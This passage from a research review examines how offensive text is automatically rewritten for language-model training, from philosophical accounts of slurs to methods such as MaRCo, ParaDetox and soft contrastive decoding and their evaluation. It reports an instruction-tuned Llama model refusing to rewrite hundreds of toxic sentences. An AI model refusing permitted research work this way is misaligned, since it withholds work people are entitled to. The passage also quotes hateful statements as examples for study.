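where N is the neutral name of the group, each p is a form of discrimination, and each d is a bad trait from a racist stereotype. Nobody deserves discrimination for belonging to a group, so nobody fits this description, and every sentence that applies a racial slur to someone is false. This makes sense of a person who says "There are no [slur]s, only Chinese people". It also means that a rewriter that puts "Chinese" in place of the slur can turn a false sentence into a true one.

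Hom supports his view with a case that happens to describe a detoxifying rewrite. Person A calls Bill a slur for Hispanic people, and person B reports, "A said that Bill is Hispanic." Hom thinks B has misreported A, and concludes that the contempt is part of what A said. This doesn't show that the contempt is part of the literal meaning of A's words, because "what A said" can include more than that. But whichever theory is right, somebody who hears only B's version will not learn that A despises Hispanic people.

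The main objection to Hom concerns sentences with "if". The sentence "If there are any [slur]s among the applicants, do not hire them" is plainly racist. But if no one can be what the slur describes, the sentence excludes nobody, and an unprejudiced person should be able to accept it. Hom replies that the sentence merely implies something racist. The speaker should then be able to cancel the implication by adding "not that I mean anything derogatory", but this doesn't cancel it.

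Michael Dummett proposed an account between these two. He thought the rules for using an old slur for Germans allow speakers to apply it to anyone who is German and then to infer that the person is cruel. Replacing the slur with "German" keeps the nationality but no longer allows the inference to cruelty. If Dummett is right, the rewriter removes a bad argument that the writer never stated.

Elisabeth Camp argues in *Slurring Perspectives* (2013) that a slur offends because it signals a perspective, an intuitive way of thinking about a whole group. Hearing the slur makes people think of the group that way, even if they don't want to. One objection is that a political bumper sticker also signals a perspective, but doesn't make passers-by feel complicit. Still, Camp's account suggests a problem for rewriters. A hostile perspective presumably also influences which stories and details a writer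 includes, and these remain after a rewriter replaces only the slur.

Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore think slurs offend because people have prohibited them, not because of what they mean. This explains why many people say "the N-word" instead of the slur itself, even when quoting it. Daniel Whiting objects that a society could be so prejudiced that nobody, including the targets, minded a slur. The word would break no prohibition there, but it would still degrade people.

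Philosophers still disagree about this. Stojnić and Lepore (2026) again reject the assumption that slurs offend because of their meaning, but Lepore no longer relies on prohibition to explain the offense. According to *Inflammatory Language*, a slur triggers negative associations only through some of its articulations (roughly, particular ways of producing the word). Jeshion (2026) replies that their argument overlooks theories that combine several mechanisms, and defends the view that slurs express an attitude.

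A developer doesn't have to know which account is right. On every account except Hom's, replacing a slur with the neutral name preserves the claim about who did what. On all of them, the replacement loses something the slur reveals about the writer. A rewriter could restore that information by describing it: "The writer, who despises Hispanic people, says that Bill is Hispanic." This is like replacing "ouch" with "I am in pain". It keeps more information than the neutral name alone, but it turns the writer's own words into a report about the writer, and it comes close to the added commentary that Jiang and colleagues told their rewriter to avoid.

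### Words that describe and judge at once

Some words both describe and judge, even though they aren't rude. The philosopher Bernard Williams called the concepts behind them "thick", and gave "cruel" and "cowardly" as examples. To call someone cruel is to say that they cause suffering and are wrong to do so. "Right" and "wrong" are thin, since they judge without describing. Allan Gibbard has suggested that racial slurs sometimes work like thick terms, so that people who aren't racist can recognise a statement containing a slur as a truth "objectionably couched". The insult "moron" seems to be thick too, because to call someone a moron is to say that they have little intelligence and to look down on them for it.

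Philosophers disagree about whether the description in a thick term like "cruel" can be separated from the judgement. If it can, some neutral description should fit every cruel act and nothing else. "Causes suffering" is too broad, because dentists cause suffering. "Causes suffering deliberately and needlessly" is closer, but "needlessly" is itself partly a judgement. John McDowell and others conclude that nobody could learn which acts count as cruel without some grasp of why people condemn them. Their opponents can answer that a neutral description exists but is too complicated to put into words.

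Suppose a former prisoner writes that the guards were cruel. A rewriter has no short, neutral substitute for "cruel". "The guards were strict" is milder and may be false, while "The guards beat the prisoners" is neutral but adds a fact the prisoner didn't state. The only safe choice is to keep "cruel", so a developer can't expect a rewriter to remove all value judgements and also preserve all the information.

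Shao and colleagues blur this distinction in their instructions to the rewriter, which they ask to turn harmful content into "legal and reasonable content that conforms to human values". Their only worked example changes "this is a terrible fact" to "this is a bad fact". The original isn't offensive, and the new version makes the same judgement more weakly instead of separating it from a description.

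### Swearing and slurs in real rewrites

Shao and colleagues print five short hateful statements with their rewrites. They chose the examples themselves, so the pairs show what can go wrong but not how often. Their usual rewriter was a small model with three billion parameters, and a larger one would probably avoid the clumsiest mistakes.

Swearing for emphasis should be the easiest kind of text to rewrite. "It's damn cold" can become "It's very cold" and lose only some of the feeling. But some swear words also describe something. Hom gives an example that uses an obscene verb in place of "botched" in the argument "If George botched his presentation, he will be fired; he botched it; so he will be fired." The argument is valid only if the verb has the same descriptive meaning both times. A rewriter has to replace such a word with an inoffensive one that means the same thing, rather than delete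 it.

In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, the writer uses an obscene idiom to say that foreigners make him or her extremely angry. The rewriter changed this to "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on". The anger was the whole content of the sentence, and the rewrite reversed it. "Foreigners make me very angry" would have kept the meaning without the obscenity, though it would still be hostile to foreigners.

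When a slur has a neutral counterpart, the rewriter can use a more mechanical method and substitute the neutral word. In another pair, the original uses a slur for Jews and says that they are in charge. The rewrite is "the Jews have taken control". On most of the accounts above, replacing the slur with "Jews" preserves the claim. But the rewriter also changed the verb, and "have taken control" suggests a seizure of power more strongly than "are in charge".

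Substitution fails when the writer isn't using the slur to classify anyone. In a third example, the writer tells somebody not to be a coward, adds a slur for gay men, and says that the task is easy. The slur is a general insult here, and replacing it with "gay man" would add a claim about the person's sexuality that the writer may not have meant. The rewriter replaced the slur with "please" and kept "coward". That is reasonable if the aim is to remove the slur, but it leaves the thick insult in place.

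The rewriter also changed a complaint about noisy black "chicks" to one about noisy "chicks", removing the neutral word "black" and keeping the condescending one. The women's race may matter little here, but a rewriter that routinely does this would delete the same word from an account of police violence or a medical study, where it could be essential.

### Claims and threats

"The Jews have taken control" is offensive because of what it claims, so rewording the claim won't make it inoffensive. Keeping the claim leaves the sentence antisemitic, while contradicting it, replacing it with a milder one or leaving it out changes the content. A rewriter therefore can't follow an instruction to preserve the meaning of such a sentence and also make it conform to human values.

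Attributing a claim to its writer solves part of the problem. "The writer claims that Jews have taken control" records that somebody believes the conspiracy theory without asserting it. Potts's test shows why this works for claims and not for slurs. A person can report a claim without believing it, but a person who uses a slur in the report, outside quotation marks, usually causes the same offence as the original speaker. A rewriter would therefore have to replace the slur as well as attribute the claim.

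Threats raise a different problem because they aren't mainly meant to describe anything. In the last of Shao and colleagues' pairs, the writer tells someone that seeing their "ugly" Muslim family makes the writer want to stab them one by one. The rewritten version is "Every time I see your family, I just want to intervene harshly." The rewriter could remove the insult "ugly" without losing much. But the stabbing is what the writer says he or she wants to do, and the family's religion is probably the reason. Without those two details, the sentence might express a social worker's frustration.

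Plain wording doesn't make a threat harmless. "I want to stab your family" contains no rude words and is still a threat. The rewriter can keep the facts by reporting them: "The writer told a Muslim family that he or she wanted to stab them." This version no longer threatens anyone. A model could learn from it that people make such threats and whom they target, but not much about how threats sound.

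### When the wording is the information

In some texts, the offensive words are the information a reader needs. In an invented example, a history book says that a newspaper called striking miners "vermin" in 1926. Rewriting this as "The newspaper criticised the miners" would be polite and true, but it would omit the insult, which is the reason the book mentions the newspaper. Dictionaries, court judgments on hate speech and research on propaganda also depend on exact wording.

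Quotation marks usually show that an ordinary insult isn't the quoter's own, so a rewriter has little reason to change a quoted word like "vermin". They help less with slurs, because many readers object to seeing certain words even in quotation. A rewriter can write "a slur for Jews" instead, as this section does. The reader still learns that the speaker used a slur and whom it targeted, but not which slur it was or how severe. This is enough for a news report about a politician's outburst, but not for a dictionary entry on the slur.

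A word's tone also depends on when it was used and who used it. "Queer" was once mainly an insult, but gay people reclaimed it, and "queer studies" is now an ordinary name for an academic subject. Other words have gone from neutral labels to serious insults. If a rewriter replaces all of these with today's polite terms, a model trained on the result can't learn that the words changed, and it may interpret older documents less accurately. The replacements could also lead it to portray past writers as more courteous about minorities than they were.

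### Does polite wording hide prejudice?

Rewriting can make prejudice harder to find, because word lists and classifiers such as Perspective rely heavily on rude words. Shao and colleagues warn that people could misuse detoxification to get statements that only look "superficially safe" past moderators. A developer could produce the same kind of text by accident. In one rewritten passage that Shao and colleagues print, the narrator has a bookshop and feels uneasy whenever a black man enters. The prejudice is unmistakable despite the mild wording, much as we would expect from Camp's account.

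A model trained on such text may learn to express prejudice politely. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on their rewrites and prompted it with the start of a sentence saying that any woman who sleeps with a trans woman is gay and should admit it. One continuation added that "it's a common belief that there are no 'good women'". They don't show what the model wrote before this training, so the rewrites may not be the cause. But a reader could mistake the continuation for a neutral report of public opinion, which would be unlikely if it were full of insults.

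The best reply to this objection is that neutral wording makes a claim easier to judge. Anyone can answer "The Jews have taken control" by saying that it is false. If the sentence contains a slur, calling it false rejects the conspiracy theory but leaves the contempt unchallenged, and negating the sentence repeats the slur. A classifier for false or demeaning claims might also work better on plain sentences than on obscene slang, though Shao and colleagues did not test this.

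The reply only works if a person or program judges the claims. A base model doesn't do so during pretraining, and rudeness may have been one of the clues that helped it tell a conspiracy forum from an encyclopedia. A developer who rewrites offensive text therefore needs to check what the text claims as well as its toxicity score.

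## How is offensive text rewritten automatically, and does it reduce toxicity?

Most automatic rewriters come from comment moderation, so they handle one sentence at a time, and their developers grade them with a toxicity classifier and a measure of similarity to the original. Language model developers also need to know whether training on the rewritten text makes a model less toxic. Shao and colleagues tested this with a method that builds on several older ones.

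### Replacing words and paraphrasing sentences

The simplest rewriter deletes every word on a list of obscenities, which often breaks the sentence. *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2021) describes CondBERT, which replaces toxic words instead of deleting them. A simple classifier first learns a toxicity weight for each word from labelled comments. CondBERT hides every word whose weight is above a threshold, and BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, suggests replacements that fit the rest of the sentence. The system penalises replacements with high toxicity weights.

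ParaGeDi, introduced in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (2021), rewrites the whole sentence. It combines a general paraphrasing model with a small language model trained to distinguish toxic from neutral text. As the paraphraser generates each word, the small model shifts the word probabilities towards the neutral style.

Both systems learn what is offensive mainly from overtly rude comments. To catch insults that contain no rude words, Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared two copies of BART, a model that restores damaged text, in *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*. They fine-tuned one copy, the expert, on a million harmless comments and the other, the anti-expert, on 100,000 toxic ones. MaRCo hides each word of a sentence in turn and has both copies predict it. If their predictions differ a lot, the word may be offensive in that context, and MaRCo masks it.

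An unmodified copy of BART then writes the new sentence, with the other two influencing each word. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e to the power of each logit by the sum over all tokens. MaRCo applies softmax to

z + a·z⁺ − b·z⁻

where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits from the unmodified model, the expert and the anti-expert, and a and b set the strength of each influence. A token that the anti-expert likes and the expert doesn't becomes less probable.

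On DynaHate, a hate-speech collection designed to fool detectors, MaRCo reduced the average Perspective toxicity score from 0.58 to 0.28, compared with 0.29 for CondBERT and 0.32 for ParaGeDi. People who compared the outputs side by side picked MaRCo's as less toxic about twice as often as either other method's. MaRCo also removed a racist joke about picking cotton, an allusion to slavery that the other two left in place.

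MaRCo often removes the offence by cutting the writer's point. In one input, the writer complains about living somewhere with "so many black people around". MaRCo changes this to "so many people around", which turns a racist remark into one about crowding. The rewrite gets a good toxicity score and a fairly good similarity score, since only one word is missing.

### Learning from human rewrites

A rewriter can also learn from examples that pair toxic sentences with inoffensive rewrites. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) collected such pairs for *ParaDetox* by paying crowd workers to rewrite toxic sentences from Reddit, Twitter and Jigsaw's data. A second group of workers checked that each rewrite kept the meaning, and a third checked that it was inoffensive. The researchers paid only for rewrites that passed both checks. They got acceptable rewrites for 12,610 of the 21,000 sentences,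 at a total cost of $812.

Workers could decline to rewrite a sentence if removing the offence would change its meaning. In "I've finally understood that wiki is nothing but a bunch of American racists", for example, the claim itself is the insult. The dataset therefore leaves out the hardest cases, so a rewriter trained on it has no examples of how to handle them. Some workers also overcorrected, replacing neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms.

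Logacheva and colleagues fine-tuned BART on the pairs and compared it with older systems. Six language-technology researchers judged 200 outputs, and the table gives the share they found inoffensive, faithful and fluent at once. The automatic score is the product of three similar measurements made by models. In the example, the writer uses an obscenity to say that the economies of "venezuela, iraq, etc" are "still" worthless.

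| System | What it wrote after "etc" | Accepted by human judges | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "still" | 21% | 0.46 |
| CondBERT | "still exist today" | 15% | 0.62 |
| ParaGeDi | "still intact" | 37% | 0.62 |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | "are still bad" | 76% | 0.68 |

Only the last system kept the writer's opinion. CondBERT had to fill the gap and used words that fit the grammar, while ParaGeDi's output meant nearly the opposite of the original. Most of this difference doesn't show up in the automatic scores. Logacheva and colleagues found almost no correlation between the automatic joint score and the human one, which is a reason to be careful with all later results that rely on automatic scores alone.

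For *APPDIA*, Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani (2022) had three sociolinguists, rather than crowd workers, rewrite about 2,000 offensive comments that Reddit's moderators had removed. They changed single words where that was enough and otherwise rephrased the whole comment. Even these experts sometimes changed the message. A comment saying that protesters should drag a politician out of his home and put him on public trial became "Protesters should go for a public trial", which drops the violence.

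The models that Atwell and colleagues trained on these pairs had trouble removing the offence while keeping the meaning. BART and T5 stayed close to the original wording, but a classifier rated only 45 and 51 per cent of their rewrites, respectively, as inoffensive. DialoGPT, a model pretrained on Reddit conversations, reached 66 per cent but kept much less of the wording. The experts' rewrites scored only 68 per cent, partly because the classifier flags harmless sentences on sensitive subjects, such as "a rape victim should not be the one to blame".

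DialoGPT kept more of the meaning when the researchers gave it the relation between a comment and the one it answered, such as whether the comment gave a reason or drew a contrast. Context also matters for training data, because a sentence in a web page usually depends on the sentences around it. A model that rewrites each sentence separately has no way to determine what "this" refers to in "this is evil".

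*MultiParaDetox* (Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko, 2024) extended the crowdsourcing method to Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. Machine-translating the English pairs worked badly because each language has its own insults. In Russian, a classifier classified as non-toxic 45 per cent of the rewrites from a model trained on translated pairs, and 77 per cent from one trained on Russian pairs. The researchers collected only openly rude text, reasoning that an inherently toxic message can hardly be paraphrased without changing its meaning.

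### Prompting a large model

Prompting a large language model makes training pairs unnecessary, but the early results were uneven. In the *MultiParaDetox* experiments, a prompted Llama model with seven billion parameters produced the least toxic Russian text of any system, but the text's average similarity to the original was only 0.29. The model also sometimes answered in the wrong language. In *GPT-DETOX*, Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj (2024) had more success with a stronger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. With a few examples in the prompt, it beat the best earlier systems on the ParaDetox test and roughly matched them on APPDIA.

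Researchers soon used large language models to write the training pairs as well. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini for all three of the crowd workers' tasks, producing 8,276 pairs of hateful sentences and rewrites. *DetoxLLM* (2024) used ChatGPT to write the pairs for training a smaller rewriter. It also tested several rewriters on insults with disguised spelling, such as "cra&p". A model trained on ParaDetox usually left the disguised words unchanged. A version of BART recognised more of them, but it changed a rude demand to delete a page and shut up into "Please remove the page and turn off the computer."

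The instructions and examples in a prompt can conflict over how much the rewriter should change. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) prompts a large model to clean a Tatar dataset with as few edits as possible while keeping the original meaning. But the first example in the prompt turns a sentence that means roughly "What a foolish person you are!" into "You are mistaken!" This replaces a description of a person with a description of an error, which is a change in meaning that the instructions forbid.

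Models trained to be harmless may also refuse to rewrite offensive text. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 671 toxic sentences to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. It refused to rewrite 278 of them, and still refused 213 when the prompt included five examples. A developer who discards the texts that a model refuses to rewrite is filtering them out, and they are probably the most offensive ones.

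### Rewarding low toxicity and similarity together

Yu and colleagues dealt with refusals by training the model further. They first fine-tuned it on about 2,000 ParaDetox pairs, after discarding pairs in which the human rewrite had drifted too far from the original. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and learns from a score. For a toxic sentence s and a rewrite o, the score was

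R(s, o) = λ · NonToxic(o) + Sim(s, o)

where NonToxic is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the rewrite is harmless, Sim is embedding similarity, and λ is a weight, set to 5. The model wrote four versions of each sentence. Training then made the versions that scored above the average of the four more probable, and the others less probable. A penalty kept the model from moving too far from where it started, which helps keep the text fluent.

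The model trained with reinforcement learning got 69.6 on the automatic joint score, compared with 67.8 for the BART model from ParaDetox and 65.4 for the human rewrites. Yu and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms human annotators, which is doubtful because the joint score agreed poorly with human judgments in the ParaDetox study. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is more convincing, because both models were graded the same way. On a dataset that neither had trained on, the reinforcement learning model scored 51.3 and the fine-tuned model 44.5, even though the reinforcement learning model had seen only a fifth of the human rewrites and the fine-tuned model had seen all of them.

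Yu and colleagues also varied λ, the weight given to the toxicity classifier in the reward. As λ rose from 1 to 5, the share of rewrites judged harmless went from 92.9 to 96.0 per cent, and similarity fell from 84.5 to 82.4. At 7, the share judged harmless dropped to 95.2 per cent. They suspect that the classifier missed some subtle toxicity, so giving it more weight could not help. They could notice this only because they used a different classifier for the final evaluation.

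### Steering the rewriter away from hate speech

In Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification (HSPD), Shao and colleagues combine a prompt with a second model, similar to MaRCo, and then pick the best of many attempts. The rewriter is a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters. The prompt tells it to make the text conform to human values and also supplies the opening words of its reply, which introduce the rewritten text. Supplying these words probably makes refusals less likely. The researchers searched the rewrites for stock phrases such as "as an AI", checked the matches by hand and found no refusals.

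The second model, which Shao and colleagues call the toxic model, is a smaller Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on DynaHate so that it predicts hate speech well. It has the same role as the anti-expert in MaRCo, and they use a variant of contrastive decoding to push the rewriter away from it.

Ordinary contrastive decoding compares a strong model with a weak or undesirable one at every token. It rules out any token that the strong model considers less than a tenth as likely as its favourite. For the rest, it replaces the strong model's logit s with

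(1 + β)·s − β·s_toxic

where β is typically 0.5. Shao and colleagues argue that this changes too much when the strong model is following an instruction to rewrite, and can produce nonsense. Their soft contrastive decoding changes only some of the logits, and by an amount that depends on how much the two models disagree.

At each step, the method measures the distance δ between the two models' predictions and converts it into a disparity factor:

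α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

If the predictions are identical, α is 0, and it approaches 1 as they move apart. The factor also determines k, the number of tokens to suppress. This is α times the size of the vocabulary, rounded up, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of half the vocabulary. The method ranks tokens by log p_toxic − log p_rewriter, which is high when the toxic model finds a token much more likely than the rewriter does. It ignores tokens for which this difference is negative and selects the top k of the others. Each selected token gets a new logit:

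s′ = s − α·|s_toxic|

The logits of all other tokens stay the same.

Suppose the rewriter has a vocabulary of only five words and has so far written "The" in its version of the post about the 14 bus. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Next word | Rewriter's logit | Toxic model's logit | Rewriter's probability | Toxic model's probability | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
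| idiots | 2.0 | 3.0 | 32% | 53% | 1.18 | 18% |
| people | 1.8 | 1.0 | 27% | 7% | 1.8 | 34% |
| company | 1.6 | 0.5 | 22% | 4% | 1.6 | 28% |
| managers | 1.0 | 0.0 | 12% | 3% | 1.0 | 15% |
| morons | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7% | 32% | −0.19 | 5% |

One way to measure the distance δ is to add up the absolute differences between the two columns of probabilities and halve the sum, which gives 0.46. Then α is 0.275. Multiplying α by the vocabulary size of five gives 1.4, which rounds up to a k of 2 (ignoring the minimum of 10). The toxic model assigns "morons" about 4.5 times the probability that the rewriter does, and "idiots" 1.6 times, so the method selects these two words. The logit of "idiots" falls by 0.275 × 3.0, or 0.82. "People" is now the most likely word, but the rewriter would still produce "idiots" about once in five or six attempts.

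Ordinary contrastive decoding would give much the same result here. With β at 0.5, "idiots" would have a probability of 16 per cent and "people" 33 per cent.

The soft version is less selective than the example suggests. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, so a disparity factor of 0.275 would let the method suppress about 41,000 of them at a single step. Lowering all of the toxic model's logits by 3 would also change what the method subtracts, even though the model's predictions would stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logit of "idiots" would become 0, so the method would subtract nothing from it. Ordinary contrastive decoding doesn't have this problem, because a constant shift cancels out. In practice, the two Qwen models' logits may well have a stable scale, and the method does work in most of Shao and colleagues' tests.

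### Choosing among eighteen versions

The rewriter picks words at random according to their probabilities, so its output varies between attempts. Shao and colleagues generate 18 versions of each text, three at each of six temperatures, which control the randomness. At the highest temperature, 1.5, unlikely words come up often. They rank the versions by the weighted sum of low toxicity and similarity described earlier, λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s, with λ set to 0.5. Three invented versions of the bus post show how λ affects the choice.

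| Version | Toxicity | Similarity | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The people who run the 14 bus moved the last one from 11.40 to 10.15 in March and told nobody." | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.940 | 0.908 |
| "The clowns who run the 14 bus moved the last one from 11.40 to 10.15 in March and told nobody." | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.830 | 0.934 |
| "The timetable of the 14 bus has changed." | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.729 |

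The neutral version with all the facts ranks first at 0.5, but at 0.1 it loses to the one that still calls the staff clowns. Neither score measures fluency, so an awkward sentence can rank first if it is mild enough and similar enough to the original. This may be a problem at high temperatures, which produce more awkward sentences.

### Training models on the rewritten text

To test whether the rewrites make a model less toxic, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four older base models on 640 randomly chosen rewrites, each at most 256 tokens long. They later added two newer models. The set is so small that one pass through it, with 16 texts in each batch, takes only 40 updates.

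The researchers then gave each model statements about minority groups from ToxiGen and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Detoxify. Perplexity, computed with LLaMA2-7B, measures how hard the continuations are to predict, and a higher value usually means less natural text. Bigram diversity is the number of different two-word sequences in the continuations, relative to their length. Each table cell gives the value for the untreated model, then the fine-tuned one.

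| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Bigram diversity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 17.5 → 21.5 | 0.43 → 0.22 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 7.5 → 18.4 | 0.41 → 0.21 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 0.42 → 0.25 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 10.7 → 25.0 | 0.43 → 0.21 | 39.3% → 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 → 0.20 | not reported | 0.40 → 0.25 | 49.4% → 46.4% |
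| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.55 → 0.20 | not reported | 0.41 → 0.24 | 47.2% → 44.2% |

Toxicity fell a lot in every model. It also fell for prompts about disabled people, from 0.40 to 0.19 in GPT2-XL, although the researchers had left that category out of the texts they rewrote. UniDetox, which fine-tunes a model on synthetic harmless text, was the strongest competing method in most tests, but it reduced GPT2-XL's toxicity only to 0.42. Shao and colleagues' abstract reports the improvement on GPT2-XL as "from 0.42 to 0.18", which compares HSPD with UniDetox and another competing method rather than with the untreated model.

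This also lowered the quality of the models' text. Bigram diversity fell by 38 to 51 per cent, so the 25 continuations of a prompt were much more alike than before. Perplexity rose in all four models for which Shao and colleagues report it, and more than doubled in LLaMA2-7B and Falcon-7B. The increase for LLaMA2-7B is exaggerated, because perplexity was measured with that same model, which assigns low perplexity to its own untreated output.

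Shao and colleagues call the effect on downstream tasks negligible. That is fair for GPT2-XL, which lost one point on MMLU, but its score was only seven points above guessing and could not fall much further. Falcon-7B lost about four points, and the newer Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B lost about three each. UniDetox lowered the newer models' scores more, by almost six points for Qwen2.5-7B and almost nine for LLaMA3.1-8B.

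The fine-tuned GPT2-XL also wrote less. The share of continuations with ten tokens or fewer, including empty ones, rose from 4.6 to 9.1 per cent. Such a short continuation is less likely to contain an insult, but there are too few of them to explain much of the improvement.

The researchers also counted how often the model used 50 words typical of the original hateful texts. It used them 40 per cent less often after fine-tuning. But the list includes "black", "white", "gay", "good" and "love" as well as obscenities, so part of the decline may come from the model mentioning minorities less often rather than insulting them less.

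### How much of the reduction comes from the rewriting?

Shao and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on the original 640 texts, or on 640 harmless texts from elsewhere. Training on unrelated harmless text, such as recipes, might also have made a model less toxic. Without these comparisons, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from rewriting hateful statements and how much from 40 or more updates on mild English sentences.

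A smaller experiment with GPT2-XL partly fills this gap. The researchers fine-tuned it on rewrites from simplified versions of HSPD, all at a temperature of 0.7. When the rewriter had only the prompt, toxicity probability was 0.48, not much below the untreated 0.54. Adding soft contrastive decoding lowered it to 0.26. The two sets of rewrites were about equally similar to the originals (0.845 and 0.847). Since the fine-tuning was otherwise the same, the difference in toxicity must come from the quality of the rewriting.

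Ranking three versions instead of taking the first raised similarity to 0.869 but also raised toxicity slightly, to 0.28. The full method, with 18 versions at six temperatures, lowered toxicity to 0.18, but it raised perplexity from 16.5 to 21.5 and cut bigram diversity from 0.29 to 0.22. Much of the quality loss therefore seems to come from the extra versions, perhaps because the higher temperatures produce mild but clumsy sentences.

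The experiment also helps with a measurement problem, which is that Detoxify is used both to select the rewrites and to evaluate the models trained on them. If it gives low toxicity scores to some kind of veiled contempt, the ranking will tend to favor rewrites that contain it, and the final test will miss it too. The more versions there are to rank, the more likely it is that the selected one has a score that is too low. Logacheva and colleagues avoided this problem by training their evaluation classifier on separate data, and Yu and colleagues used different classifiers for the reward and the evaluation.

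This overlap can't explain the whole result, because toxicity fell to 0.26 before Detoxify had selected anything, but it could explain some of the further drop to 0.18. Detoxify also reacts strongly to profanity, so the test may overstate how much less hateful the models are. Shao and colleagues did not have people judge the continuations.

There is less evidence for the soft version of contrastive decoding than for the general idea. The next table compares three ways to produce the rewrites for the larger models. The first number in each cell is the toxicity probability for the groups covered by the rewritten texts, and the second is for disabled people.

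| Model trained on the rewrites | Prompt only | Ordinary contrastive decoding | Soft contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.25 / 0.30 | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.22 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.19 / 0.29 | 0.19 / 0.23 | 0.16 / 0.19 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.18 / 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.13 / 0.15 |

On LLaMA2-7B, ordinary contrastive decoding did better than the soft version, and it also gave lower perplexity and a slightly higher MMLU score. The soft version's best result on that model, the 0.16 in the earlier table, comes from a different way of measuring δ. The soft version did better on the other two models, most clearly for the group that the rewritten texts did not cover. The LLaMA2-7B figures don't support Shao and colleagues' claim that ordinary contrastive decoding is inferior to HSPD.

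With these larger models, the prompt alone accounted for most of the reduction in toxicity. It lowered OPT-6.7B's score from 0.79 to 0.19, and soft contrastive decoding lowered it by only another 0.03. It is unclear why the prompt helped GPT2-XL so much less.

The size of the rewriter matters more than the decoding method. Shao and colleagues tried Qwen2.5 rewriters with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each paired with the same small toxic model. Soft contrastive decoding helped the 3-billion model but made the 0.5-billion model's text worse. With the 7-billion model, it barely changed toxicity and slightly reduced quality. Larger rewriters removed more toxicity overall, whatever the decoding method. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), another study in which language models rewrote ToxiGen text, also found that almost none of the output scored as toxic (about 0.01 per cent of a set built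 from 20,000 samples). A developer who can run a rewriter well above seven billion parameters probably needs only a good prompt and a way to check that the meaning is preserved.

A large rewriter may need too much computing power to process a whole pretraining corpus. HSPD generates 18 versions of every text with two models running side by side. This is feasible for a few thousand short posts on the single graphics processor that Shao and colleagues used, but billions of web pages would require far more computation. The researchers present the method as a way to clean pretraining data so that a model never learns the toxicity. Their experiments don't test this, because all six models were pretrained on ordinary web text before they were given any rewrites.

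## How much meaning is lost in rewriting, and can the loss be measured?

A developer who trains a model on rewritten text needs to know how much of the original meaning survived. Researchers usually estimate this by combining three automatic scores into one. The scores often agree poorly with human judgement, and a rewrite can score well even if it gets a fact wrong.

### Three scores and their product

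Style accuracy is the share of rewrites that a toxicity classifier labels harmless. Content similarity is how close each rewrite is to its original, usually the cosine between their embeddings. Fluency is the share of rewrites that another classifier accepts as grammatical. For n originals x₁, …, xₙ and their rewrites y₁, …, yₙ, the joint score is

J = (1/n) Σ STA(yᵢ) · SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) · FL(yᵢ)

Each rewrite usually scores either 0 or 1 for style (STA) and for fluency (FL), and normally between 0 and 1 for similarity (SIM). A rewrite that is still offensive or is ungrammatical therefore scores 0 overall, however close it is to the original.

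Suppose a rewriter makes four attempts at the post about the 14 bus. The scores here are invented.

| Attempt | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post, unchanged | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| A neutral version that says the company did not announce the change | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |
| The same version, but saying that the company did announce it | 1 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.86 |
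| "People run the 14 bus moved last one 11.40 10.15 March nobody" | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The joint score is the average of the last column, 0.43. Averaging each measure first and then multiplying the averages would give 0.49, because the high similarity scores of the two failed attempts would still count. The version with the false statement has the highest score of the four, since none of the three measures accounts for factual accuracy.

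Style accuracy and similarity are hard to raise together, because removing the offence means changing words, which lowers the similarity. When Yu and colleagues compared older systems on the ParaDetox test, *DetoxLLM*'s rewriter made 95 per cent of the sentences harmless, with an average similarity of 0.59. A more cautious system called YOPO reached only 82 per cent, with a similarity of 0.89. Changing the prompt can shift the balance within a single model. In the experiments of Pesaranghader and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a style accuracy of 0.97 and a similarity of 0.74 when the prompt contained only an instruction. With ten well-chosen examples in the prompt, the figures were 0.93 and 0.87.

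If similarity is the only measure, a system can score well by leaving the text unchanged. *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2023) scored unchanged copies of toxic English sentences as a baseline. The copies had a similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the BART model trained on ParaDetox and 0.56 for rewrites by people. (Even a perfect copy scores below 1 because the measure is a model trained to predict human ratings.) The joint score corrects for this by including a style score, which is 0 for nearly all the copies.

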